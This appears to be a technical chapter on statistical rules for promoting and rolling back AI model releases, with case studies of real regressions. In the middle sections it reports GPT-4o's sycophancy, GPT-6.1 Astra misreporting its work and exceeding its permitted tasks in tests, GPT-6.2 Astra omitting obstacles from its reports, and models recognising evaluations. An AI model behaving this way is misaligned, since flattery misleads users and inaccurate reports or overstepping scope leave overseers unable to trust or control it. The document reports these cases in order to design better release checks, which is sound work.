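Most teams should probably set both a limit relative to the control and a fixed floor, with a different action for each. If the candidate does much worse than the control, automatic rollback is justified. If it falls below the floor but does no worse than the control, the system should stop promotions and alert a person, because the cause is probably something other than the candidate. For a few faults, such as showing one customer's address to another, a single confirmed case should be enough to withdraw the candidate, without any comparison to the control.

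### Late outcomes, proxies and small groups

In the example, a customer's true outcome arrives three days after the chat. The early rollback line therefore uses a *proxy*, a faster measure that the team uses in place of the outcome it cares about. Here the proxy is a customer's request for a human agent, which comes within minutes. If 15 percent of the incumbent's customers ask for a human, an equally good candidate would cross the line by chance about once in a thousand releases, while a candidate that raised requests by 8 percentage points would cross it about 96 percent of the time.

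The promotion line does not use the proxy because a candidate can reduce requests for a human without solving problems, by making the option hard to find or by wearing customers out. Proxies are more useful for rollback than for promotion because acting on a misleading alarm incurs *F*, while promoting on a misleading improvement risks *M*. Before relying on a proxy, a team should check whether it moved in the same direction as the slower outcome in past releases.

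Averages hide faults that affect few people. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that at first sent about 0.8 percent of requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A later change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse service than the average suggested. About 30 percent of users of the coding tool Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, in part because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

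A fault that seriously affects a small group can barely change the average. Suppose a fault affects 0.8 percent of the shop's customers and cuts their resolution rate from 80 to 60 percent. The overall rate falls by only 0.16 points. To detect that drop nine times in ten, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the team would need about a million customers per version. If it examined the affected group separately, it would need only about 11,000 per version, enough to include the roughly 86 affected customers the test requires. The team has to know which group to examine, but it can name likely ones in advance, such as customers writing in each language or those with very long chats.

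#### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a decline in Claude Code's quality to three separate changes to the product around the models. Anthropic began investigating users' complaints that the tool had become worse in early March 2026. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

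On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. The metric worked in this case, since tests had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks and much faster answers. Users disliked the trade, and the company reversed it on 7 April. Setting a margin for lost intelligence before the test would have forced the team to decide how much loss the extra speed justified, although it could still have chosen a margin that users would reject.

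The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it also deleted reasoning on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code review, automated tests and trials by staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the bug from Anthropic's engineers, who did not fix it until 10 April. Resumed sessions were a small group, and an overall average can hide problems in small groups. The team could have identified this group in advance, because the change applied only to it.

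The third change is the clearest case of a regression that the metrics missed. On 16 April Anthropic added a standing instruction to keep answers short, after its chosen evaluations had shown no decline in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An automatic rule would have missed this drop because that evaluation was not part of the original testing. The company removed the instruction on 20 April. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the standing instructions, and to release more gradually any change that might make the model less capable.

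### How guardrails add up

A broader set of metrics catches more faults and also raises more false alarms. Suppose a rule rolls back a candidate if any one of 20 guardrail metrics signals harm, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so for a sound candidate. If the metrics are independent, the chance of a false rollback is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{20} = 1-0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

Of the 950 sound releases in the earlier example, the team would withdraw about 173, compared with 9 or 10 if it used one metric. At $2,000 each, the extra withdrawals would cost about $327,000. Real metrics usually overlap, since a slow model also annoys customers, and this overlap reduces the number of withdrawals. However the metrics are related, the chance of withdrawing a sound release cannot exceed 20 × 1 percent, or 20 percent.

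A team can bring the total false-alarm rate back to about 1 percent by allowing each metric only 0.05 percent, but this makes every metric less sensitive. A fault large enough to shift one metric by 3.29 standard errors would trigger the original threshold about 83 percent of the time and the tighter one only 50 percent of the time. To get back to 83 percent, the canary would need about two-thirds more data, which would add delay and exposure.

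A candidate must pass every guardrail to be promoted, so each guardrail the team adds makes both wrong and right promotions less likely. If a sound candidate has a 95 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 36 percent chance of passing them all. The other 64 percent of sound candidates stay in the hold region or go back for another attempt.

It makes sense to keep automatic rollback for the few metrics whose worsening does the most damage, and to let the others block promotion or alert a person. The team can also divide its allowance for false rollbacks unequally, giving more to the metrics that detect the most harmful faults. It has to count each metric in each subgroup as a separate test, so four metrics measured in five languages make 20 tests.

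### GPT-4o: a metric that favoured the fault

The A/B test for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 judged the candidate partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had served as a training reward, so more metrics of the same kind would not have stopped the update. A model trained to earn approval is likely to do well on a measure of approval, whether or not its answers have become more useful. Training on the clicks therefore made them a less reliable proxy for lasting satisfaction. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts, attributes the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

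The second account adds what happened before the release. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not turned any of that work into a release test. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious use. The expert testers were uneasy, mainly about the model's tone and style, so OpenAI considered holding the update back. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

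The model served some users for about five days, from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A stricter promotion rule could have prevented the episode, while a better rollback rule could have shortened it by perhaps a day or two, since staff had spent the weekend watching early signals.

The most direct rule would have tested for sycophancy itself. For example, testers could give both versions several hundred prompts in which a user states a false belief or a reckless plan, and refuse promotion if the candidate's endorsement rate is more than 2 percentage points above the incumbent's. This would very likely have caught the change, since users noticed it within days. Someone has to think of sycophancy beforehand to write such a rule, and OpenAI's staff had done so.

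A rule that needed less foresight would have stopped promotion until someone had investigated every written concern from an expert tester. The example rule for the support model contains such a clause. But experienced testers probably find something slightly odd in many sound candidates, and a team that waits indefinitely each time will release very little. A time limit helps. For example, the team might get a week to turn the concern into a test, after which a named manager may promote the candidate and record why. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. It treats problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, and has committed to act on qualitative signals even when A/B results look good.

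A third rule is that a measure used as a training reward, such as clicks, should not count as evidence for promotion, though it can still count towards rollback. If a model does worse even on the measure it was trained to improve, something has probably gone wrong.

Models may also do better on a test because they recognise it as one. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes more signs of such recognition than in GPT-6 Astra. Offline scores from a model like this are weaker evidence for promotion than the same scores from a model that can't tell a test from ordinary use. Outsiders can also manipulate metrics, which affects how a team should carry out a rollback.

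#### GPT-6.1 Astra: a decision against promotion

OpenAI decided differently in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company gave up a release planned for October after the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

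Halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was a human judgement, and Jain described why it was difficult. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) quotes Jain on the need for a line between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task runs into difficulty. A written rule that measured only overstepping would favour a model that gives up early, so it would also need a metric for unfinished work. There was time to deliberate because the model was not yet serving the public, so each day of review delayed an improvement but exposed no customers to the fault. Harm continues while people deliberate over a rollback, but this concern hardly applies to a promotion that has not happened.

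The delay was moderate. GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had kept the base model and planned to look for the cause and retrain, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

A published rule would have let outsiders check whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard as GPT-6.1 Astra. The safety report that thezvi quotes found GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The later model's lapse may well have been smaller or less serious. But Jain had said only that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on two safety evaluations, and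 The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the original news report did not identify them. Without the names of the tests and the margins, outsiders cannot tell from the September announcement whether OpenAI changed its standard.

### Acceptance criteria with legal force

Makers of medical devices in the United States can agree on such criteria with their regulator. A company normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That process is poorly suited to a model retrained every few months. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes its intended changes in advance, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device,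 and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

In guidance finalised in December 2024 for devices that use AI, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how the update will reach users. If a modified model fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the modification out. For instance, a maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans could commit to releasing a retrained version only if sensitivity and specificity both stayed above stated values on a fixed set of scans.

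These plans mainly govern promotion. The law lets the FDA require a manufacturer to give notice if a device does not function as intended under its plan, but it does not require automatic rollback. The plans do make it hard to change the criteria after a disappointing result, because the manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA to do so. A software team has no such obstacle if any engineer can edit the file that holds its rules. It should at least require a second person to approve changes and apply them only to candidates whose tests have not yet begun.

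## Deciding when the evidence is enough

The support model's rule compares the candidate with the incumbent once, after a week of chats, so a candidate that is clearly worse on the first evening may keep serving customers for the rest of the week. A team would rather check every hour and act as soon as the results are bad enough, but it cannot use the same threshold for hourly checks. After 100 customers per version, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so a candidate equal to the incumbent has about a 40 percent chance of measuring more than 1.5 points worse. At the end of the week, that chance is 2 percent.

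### Why repeated checks cause false rollbacks

An ordinary significance test accounts for sample size, but its error rate holds only if the team checks the results once. Suppose a team compares two identical versions at the 5 percent level and stops at the first significant difference. It will raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time with one check, about 14 percent with five equally spaced checks, 19 percent with ten, and 37 percent with a hundred. Each check is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is certain.

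Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, measured the effect in a simulation. They generated 100 pairs of data streams with no real difference and tested each pair after every new observation, up to 5,000 per stream. Two standard tests at the 5 percent level raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 pairs. A *sequential test*, whose error rate stays within its set limit no matter how often the data is checked, raised none. They had seen developers at Netflix, where they worked, rerun ordinary tests during canaries, hoping to catch faults early.

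A team that needs to check results only a few times can use a stricter threshold at each check, as clinical trials do. Pocock's method uses the same threshold every time, a p-value of about 0.016 for five checks. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires a very large difference at the first check and relaxes the threshold to about 0.04 by the last. Pocock's method is better suited to rollback because it can catch a bad fault on the first day, while O'Brien–Fleming is better for promotion, where an early lead shouldn't count for much.

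Repeated looks are only one cause of false alarms. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic health checks on every code and configuration change that enters production at the company, where most pipelines roll back if a check fails. Some checks had thresholds so tight that ordinary fluctuations crossed them. Others ran on too few machines, or reacted to faults in services that the team did not control, a problem that a sequential test would not have fixed. Over a year, Meta cut the false-positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 percent by measuring how often each check was right and improving the default checks.

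### Wald's test with two unequal boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. To use it, a team first defines a sound candidate and a harmful one. In this invented example, a sound candidate fails on 2 percent of requests and a harmful one on 3 percent. The team also chooses the error rates it will accept, here 10 percent for false rollbacks and 1 percent for missed rollbacks. It should derive those rates from the costs *F* and *M*.

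The pipeline then keeps a running likelihood ratio, *L*, which starts at 1. A failed request is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5 times as probable from a harmful candidate as from a sound one, so each failure multiplies *L* by 1.5. Each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The pipeline rolls back when *L* reaches an upper boundary, promotes when *L* falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues the test. If α is the accepted rate of false rollbacks and β the accepted rate of missed ones, Wald's boundaries are

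$$\text{roll back at } L \ge \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}=\frac{0.99}{0.10}=9.9,\qquad \text{promote at } L \le \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}=\frac{0.01}{0.90}=\frac{1}{90}.$$

These boundaries work because every series of results that ends in rollback is at least 9.9 times as probable from a harmful candidate as from a sound one. The pipeline is therefore at least 9.9 times as likely to roll back a harmful candidate as a sound one. If it has a 99 percent chance of rolling back a harmful candidate, it has at most a 10 percent chance of rolling back a sound one. The same argument at the lower boundary limits missed rollbacks to 1 percent. Neither limit depends on how often the pipeline checks the results, so the pipeline can check after every request.

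Rollback therefore requires evidence of about 10 to 1 for harm, and promotion requires 90 to 1 for soundness. In terms of failures, the rule looks like this:

| Requests so far (invented example) | Roll back | Keep testing | Promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 or more failures | 0–7 | not yet possible |
| 500 | 18 or more | 2–17 | 0–1 |
| 1,000 | 31 or more | 14–30 | 13 or fewer |
| 2,000 | 55 or more | 39–54 | 38 or fewer |

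Six failures in a row are enough for a rollback, whereas promotion requires at least 439 requests without a failure. The middle column shows the hold region.

To estimate how long the test takes, divide the average distance that the logarithm of *L* has to travel by its average movement per request. For a harmful candidate this gives

$$\frac{0.99\ln 9.9+0.01\ln(1/90)}{0.03\ln 1.5+0.97\ln(0.97/0.98)}\approx\frac{2.22}{0.0022}\approx 1{,}000 \text{ requests.}$$

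For a sound candidate, the same calculation gives 3.82/0.0019, or about 2,000 requests. Both figures are slightly low because the last request usually carries *L* a little past the boundary. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 3,300 requests. A candidate that failed on 20 percent of requests, as in Google's example of a broken program, would be rolled back after only 30 to 40.

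Savings like these also matter in offline tests, where a single trial of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps) may cost between one cent and a dollar. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore adapts Wald's test to agents. It reports a regression only if the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

When a false rollback is the worse error, as with an urgent repair, the team can swap the two error rates. Rollback then requires evidence of 90 to 1, and promotion about 10 to 1. On average, rolling back a harmful repair takes about 1,700 requests, and promoting a sound one takes about 1,100.

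#### What the test assumes

The test takes longest when a candidate's true failure rate is between the two stated rates. At a rate of about 2.5 percent, *L* tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the test takes about 2,500 requests on average, sometimes far more. About two-thirds of such candidates are rolled back, because the rollback boundary is closer. The team should set a maximum sample size and decide in advance what happens when a candidate reaches it.

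The calculation also treats each request as independent. Six failures in a row might all come from one customer with a broken browser, so the team should count one request per customer, as the support model's rule does.

A larger problem is that the example tests against fixed failure rates, so an outage that affects both versions could trigger a rollback. Lindon and Malek (2020) show how to avoid this in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* by looking only at which version each failure came from. When two versions get equal traffic, each new failure is equally likely to come from either if they fail at the same rate. If the candidate fails on 3 percent of requests and the incumbent on 2 percent, 60 percent of the failures come from the candidate. An outage that doubles both rates does not change these proportions.

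The same idea works with Wald's test. Each failure of the candidate multiplies *L* by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each failure of the incumbent multiplies it by 0.8. With the same boundaries, rolling back a harmful candidate takes about 110 failures, or 2,200 requests to each version, and promoting a sound one takes about 4,700 requests to each. Protection against shared outages therefore more than doubles the number of requests the candidate must serve. The protection is also incomplete, because an outage that adds the same number of failures to both versions, instead of multiplying them, moves each version's share of the failures towards 50 percent and can hide a harmful candidate.

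### Confidence sequences

Wald's test requires the team to name two failure rates. With a *confidence sequence*, the team can instead estimate the size of the difference as the data come in. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. A 95 percent confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value.

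Lindon and Malek build theirs in four steps, which are easiest to follow as a bet against a particular value of the candidate's share of failures, such as one half.

1. The bettor starts with a stake of 1. After each observation, the stake grows or shrinks according to how much better a range of other values predicted that observation.
2. If the value is correct, the bet is fair, so the stake is expected to stay the same at every step.
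3. In a fair bet of this kind, the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore reject the value as soon as the stake reaches 20, and will be wrong at most 5 percent of the time, however often it looks.
4. Repeating the bet against every possible value leaves a set of values that the team has not rejected. That set is the current interval.

In one simulation, three outcomes had true probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent, and after 144 observations the test rejected the hypothesis that they were 10, 40 and 50 percent.

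The pipeline can compare these intervals with the margin. The support model's margin is 1.5 points, and the results here are again invented. If the interval for the candidate's loss runs from 1.8 to 3.1 points, all of it is beyond the margin and the pipeline rolls back. If it runs from −0.6 to 1.2 points, all of it is inside the margin and the pipeline can promote. An interval from 0.4 to 3.0 points supports neither decision. To require less evidence for rollback than for promotion, the team can use a 90 percent confidence sequence for rollback and a 99 percent one for promotion.

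This freedom to look at any time usually means wider intervals. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) disputes that this loss of precision is necessary. It shows how to turn any ordinary test with a planned sample size into a sequential one that gives the same answer at the planned end. Before then, the sequential version reports how likely the final test is to reject, given the data so far and assuming no real difference. But to keep the guarantee, a team that wants to act early on a reported value of 0.9 has to roll back at random, with probability 0.9. Few engineers would want to defend a random decision to the colleague whose release was rolled back, so early rollback still has a drawback in practice.

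### Netflix's canary tests

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian used confidence sequences to test new versions of Netflix's apps. They compared whole distributions because an average can hide faults. In their example, a new version could leave the average play delay (the time between pressing play and the start of the video) unchanged but make very long waits more common. Those waits mainly affect people with slow connections, who are already the most likely to cancel.

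Their method therefore draws a confidence band around each version's distribution of play delay. If the candidate should not increase play delay, the test rejects it as soon as the bands show that, for some length of time, a smaller share of its videos than of the current version's start within that time. The developer also sets a tolerance, and the test accepts the candidate as approximately equal once the whole band for the difference between the versions lies within it. Without this second rule, a canary for a sound candidate would probably run forever.

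Acceptance can take a lot of data. For a tolerance of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the published formulas guarantee a decision only after about 52,000 observations per version. Netflix can collect that many quickly, but the invented support model gets only 6,000 customers per version in a week. At 10,000 observations, bands that allow continuous looks are about twice as wide as bands for a single look, so they need roughly four times the data for equal precision. A small service that needs only three or four looks would do better with Pocock's method.

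Lindon and colleagues report two real faults. In one canary, the test detected an increase in play delay after about 65 seconds. The likely rise in the median was between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier method, which relied on ordinary tests, would have taken 30 minutes or longer. The tests alerted developers but did not roll back the release, so recovery time also depended on how fast somebody responded. Two detections are not enough to establish how often the method misses faults or how long sound releases had to wait.

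#### Faults that take time to appear

A fault can be detected within seconds only if it shows up within seconds. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) extends the approach to delayed harm. Its example is a memory leak that gradually uses up a device's memory until the device crashes. Some devices crash within minutes and others only after hours, and devices keep joining the canary while it runs.

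The method estimates how many devices would have crashed by now if all had been running the candidate, and how many if all had been running the incumbent. It computes a confidence sequence for each version and combines the two. The combined intervals contained the true difference at every moment in 99 percent of 200 simulated repetitions. The target was 95 percent, so the intervals were somewhat wider than necessary. In a real canary that split devices equally, the method showed an increase in crashes almost immediately. According to the paper, it is crucial to stop such a test and roll back if the candidate is significantly worse.

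Lindon and Kallus are more careful about declaring a winner early. In their main simulation, the new version produced revenue sooner but less of it, so it led at first and later fell behind. They therefore say that their intervals describe what has happened so far, and that in many cases the team should keep watching until it has observed every user for a fixed period. This is a good reason for a release pipeline to wait for the whole period before promoting a candidate. Early evidence for rollback can sometimes mislead in the same way, since a candidate might make the same number of devices crash, only earlier, but a few hours of extra crashes are harmful in themselves.

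### "No harm found" and "no worse than the margin"

A candidate may be harmful even if a test finds no significant harm, because the canary may be too small to detect it. Suppose the support model's canary has only 200 customers per version, and the candidate's true resolution rate is 3 points lower than the incumbent's. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level would find a significant drop only about 18 percent of the time. With 6,000 customers per version, it would find the drop about 99 percent of the time. If a pipeline promotes whenever it finds no significant harm, running a smaller canary makes it more likely to promote a bad candidate.

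A candidate can pass even with no data. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes a canary system for safety-critical AI that controls robots and other physical machines. One of its automated tests requires the system to promote a canary that received no traffic during its trial period. This keeps the pipeline from getting stuck, but the new version takes over with no evidence from live use. Holding it or rolling it back would usually be safer.

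Clinical researchers use a *non-inferiority test* for this problem. It starts from the assumption that the candidate is worse by at least the margin and allows promotion only if the data rule this out. The support model's promotion line works this way. A small canary makes promotion harder. With 200 customers per version instead of 6,000, the candidate would have to measure more than 5 points above the incumbent to pass.

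Promotion needs stronger evidence because it exposes all users to the candidate, usually ends the comparison with the incumbent, and makes the candidate the standard for later releases. A team releasing an urgent security fix may still accept a larger increase in response time if it tests separately that the fix works.

Uber's approach falls between these two. Its system treats a release as safe if a sequential test has found no regression by the planned sample size. Uber chooses a sample large enough to detect a regression of the stated size, so the absence of an alarm at the end is evidence against one. The absence of an alarm after only the first few hundred users would be weak evidence.

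Large samples can instead make the rollback and promotion rules conflict. With a million customers per version, a loss of half a point is highly significant and also clearly within a margin of 1.5 points. A rule that rolls back any significant loss and promotes any loss within the margin would then require both. The team can avoid this by measuring both decisions against the same margin. The size of that margin then matters a great deal, which is why Sadeghian and colleagues treat rollback margins and window lengths as experimental variables instead of setting them by convention.

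### Small losses that add up

Even a correct non-inferiority test allows a small loss each time, so the support model could lose 5 points over ten promotions that each lose half a point. Medical statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated repeated updates to diagnostic models in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They scored each model on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new model could be up to 5 points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. The simulated manufacturer proposed models that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, then did the reverse, so every two updates lowered both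 measures by 1.25 points.

When the policy compared each proposal only with the latest approved model, it approved about nine replacements on average. Each replacement looked like a reasonable trade, but together they lowered specificity from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. A policy that compared every proposal with the first model limited the decline, ending with a specificity of 0.778 and a sensitivity of 0.779.

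Comparing only with the first model failed in another simulation, where the proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. Specificity started at 0.697, so a model could lose most of the later gains and still beat the original. The first-model policy approved about 42 replacements and ended with a specificity of 0.749, compared with 0.801 for the policy of comparing with the latest model. Feng and colleagues recommend requiring a proposal to be acceptable against every model approved so far, starting with the oldest. This did well in both simulations, ending at 0.781 in the first and 0.799 in the second.

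The policies Feng and colleagues recommend also limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period, which makes them slower to approve changes. When every proposal was a large improvement, average specificity over the run was 0.753 under the stricter of the two policies, 0.770 when proposals were compared only with the latest model, and 0.790 when everything was approved. The policies also broke down when conditions changed so much that the ranking of the models kept changing. The researchers suggest that human experts could review the whole series every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

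Few companies can keep every old model running, but keeping one early model as a reference is practical. Besides comparing each candidate with the incumbent, the team could reject any candidate that scores more than 2 points below the reference. A later version that proves clearly better than the reference would replace it, so the standard can rise but does not slip with each small loss. One of Feng and colleagues' policies uses a similar series of benchmarks.

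The reference also makes a decline much easier to detect. With a resolution rate of 80 percent, detecting a loss of half a point four times in five takes about 80,000 customers per version, while detecting the accumulated loss of 5 points takes only about 860. A team with too few customers to detect each loss can still detect their sum. But the old model will become less accurate as customers' questions change, and successive candidates could then keep getting worse and still beat it. The team therefore also needs a fixed minimum for performance.

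### What clinical trials can and cannot justify

Medical trials have long allowed researchers to stop on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. A common rule for stopping early for benefit requires a p-value of 0.001 or less. The Women's Health Initiative, which tested oestrogen plus progestin in about 16,600 women, allowed a one-sided error rate of 2.5 percent for benefit and 5 percent for harm, with stricter limits for some outcomes because it monitored several. The organisers stopped the trial in 2002, about three years early, after the results for breast cancer crossed the boundary for harm.

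The ethical argument is that nobody should keep giving volunteers a treatment that is probably hurting them just to get a more precise estimate. This argument applies at least as strongly to customers in a canary, who usually haven't agreed to take part in a test.

Statisticians and doctors have several objections to setting a low threshold for stopping a trial for harm. Early differences can reverse, as when an operation is risky in the first month but prolongs life afterwards. Users of a redesigned assistant may likewise do worse for a few days while they get used to it. Trials stopped when the measured difference is extreme also tend to exaggerate the effect. A team that rolls back early should therefore expect the candidate's true fault to be somewhat smaller than measured, and consider this when deciding whether the candidate is worth repairing.

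Another objection is that weak evidence may not persuade anyone. Doctors were already prescribing the hormones widely in 2002, and a trial stopped on slight evidence of harm might not have changed their prescribing. This matters less for a rollback, because a rollback only changes which version the pipeline serves. The engineers who built the candidate may still want better evidence before they abandon it.

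The most serious objection to stopping medical trials easily is that a false alarm can deprive future patients of a useful treatment, because a large trial that has stopped may never restart. This objection is weak for an ordinary model release, since the team can resubmit the candidate. It is much stronger for an urgent repair, or for a candidate that will fail on the same metric every time, so the medical precedent gives little support for easy rollback in those cases.

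## Carrying out the rollback

When the results cross the rollback line, the pipeline has to return users to the incumbent. The earlier cost examples assumed that this always works, but a rollback is a change to a running service and can fail. AWS's *Implement change* recommends runbooks (procedures written in advance) for routine work such as deployments. A team needs one for rollback even if the pipeline normally handles it, because an engineer may have to finish it by hand.

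### The order of the steps

The pipeline should first stop the candidate from reaching new users by canceling any planned increase in the canary's share and halting installation on more machines. It should also block the candidate's version number, since a process that keeps every server on the latest release could otherwise reinstall the candidate minutes later. These steps take seconds, so they help even when the rest of the rollback takes hours.

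The pipeline then sends traffic back to the incumbent. This is easy during a canary because the incumbent is still serving most users. *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, from the documentation of the widely used release tool Argo Rollouts, gives an example in which the tool sets the canary's share of traffic to zero after three success-rate measurements below 95 percent.

After a full release, the old version may no longer be running. When Argo Rollouts switches all traffic at once and the final checks pass, it starts shutting down the old version after 30 seconds by default. Many model faults take hours or days to appear, so a team that relies on fast rollback has to keep the old version running much longer and pay for the extra machines.

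Without a second set of machines, the pipeline has to replace the candidate one batch of servers at a time. According to AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, a typical rolling deployment replaces at most 33 percent of the servers at once so that the others can carry the load, and a fast rollback can use batches of the same size. If loading a large model takes 20 minutes per batch (an invented figure), a full rollback takes at least an hour.

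Some customers will be in the middle of a conversation when the rollback happens. If the incumbent takes over, it inherits a history that the candidate partly wrote, and it may build on the candidate's mistakes. If the candidate finishes the conversation, the harm lasts longer. Letting the candidate finish is probably better if the loss of quality is small. If the fault is dangerous, the service should end the conversation and start a new one with the incumbent.

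### Restoring what changed with the model

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are only one part of a release. Restoring older weights would not have fixed any of the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, because those faults came from changes to the product around the models. It is also common for a team to restore the old weights while the rest of the release is still set up for the candidate. For the invented support model, a team might plan as follows.

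| Changed with the model | What can happen if only the weights return | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Standing prompt | The old model receives instructions written for the new model's habits. | Store each prompt with its model and restore them together. |
| Input features | The old model lacks inputs it was trained to use. | Keep producing the old features. |
| Tools | The old model requests a refund in a form the new refund tool rejects. | Keep the old tool interface working. |
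| Search index | The index holds help pages in the new model's numerical encoding, which the old model cannot use. | Keep the old index up to date. |
| Stored memory | The old model reads false notes that the candidate wrote about customers. | Label each note with the version that wrote it. |
| Data format | The old software cannot read new records. | Change the format in two stages. |

With the weights, that makes seven parts. If each has an old and a new version, there are 128 possible combinations, and the team has probably tested only two of them. The pipeline should therefore record the exact version of every part in each release and restore the whole set during a rollback.

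Memory needs more care, because customers keep using the service during the canary. If a customer changes a delivery address on Tuesday and the team restores Monday's copy of the database, the new address disappears. With labelled notes, the team can remove what the candidate wrote and keep what customers entered. The team has to correct effects outside the database one by one, because it cannot unsend an email or quietly take back a refund that the candidate granted. Records that could enter later training need separate cleaning.

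Withdrawn input features can be difficult to roll back even if the system can restore them instantly. In Meta's system for withdrawing features from ranking models, operators can restore the original inputs by changing a configuration, without retraining. But the models keep training while the features are missing, and may adapt to their absence. Di and colleagues found that abruptly removing 50 important features lowered online performance by 0.83 percent, compared with 0.37 percent for gradual removal. They report no measurements for sudden restoration, but like sudden removal, it changes the model's inputs abruptly. A team that needs a fast reversal should probably also restore a copy of the model from before the withdrawal.

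### Changing formats in two stages

AWS found that the most common obstacle to rollback is a change of protocol, meaning the form in which programs store or exchange data. Some of these changes look trivial. Suppose two servers signal to each other every five seconds, and each closes the connection if it receives no signal for longer than that. If a release lengthens the interval to ten seconds, old servers will start dropping their connections to new ones. This happens during both the release and a rollback, when both versions are running.

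AWS avoids the problem by splitting such a change into two releases. In its example, a service switches its stored data from XML to JSON.

1. In the *Prepare* release, every server learns to read JSON but continues to write XML. The team can undo this release safely because no JSON data exists yet.
2. In the *Activate* release, servers begin to write JSON. If the team undoes this release, the servers return to the Prepare version, which can read both formats.

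The team can undo either release individually, but it cannot undo both, because the original software cannot read JSON. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the releases to make sure nobody will need the original version. It also checks that every server has received the Prepare release. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so a server could miss the first release and then fail to read data after the second. After both releases, the software must still be able to read XML until the team has rewritten all the old records.

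If the support model's new version stores customer notes in a new format, the team should first release the code that reads that format with the old model and let it run for several days. That combination then becomes the incumbent. The delay is a good reason to keep format changes out of urgent repairs.

AWS tests rollback before a release by installing the new version on about half of a test fleet, then on all of it, and then returning every server to the old version. Each stage lasts long enough for all the regular background jobs to run at least once. Earlier test environments had missed faults because each service had only one server, or because engineers updated all the servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran side by side. When several services change together, AWS updates the programs that read data before those that write it, and reverses that order during a rollback.

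### Confirming recovery and recording the cause

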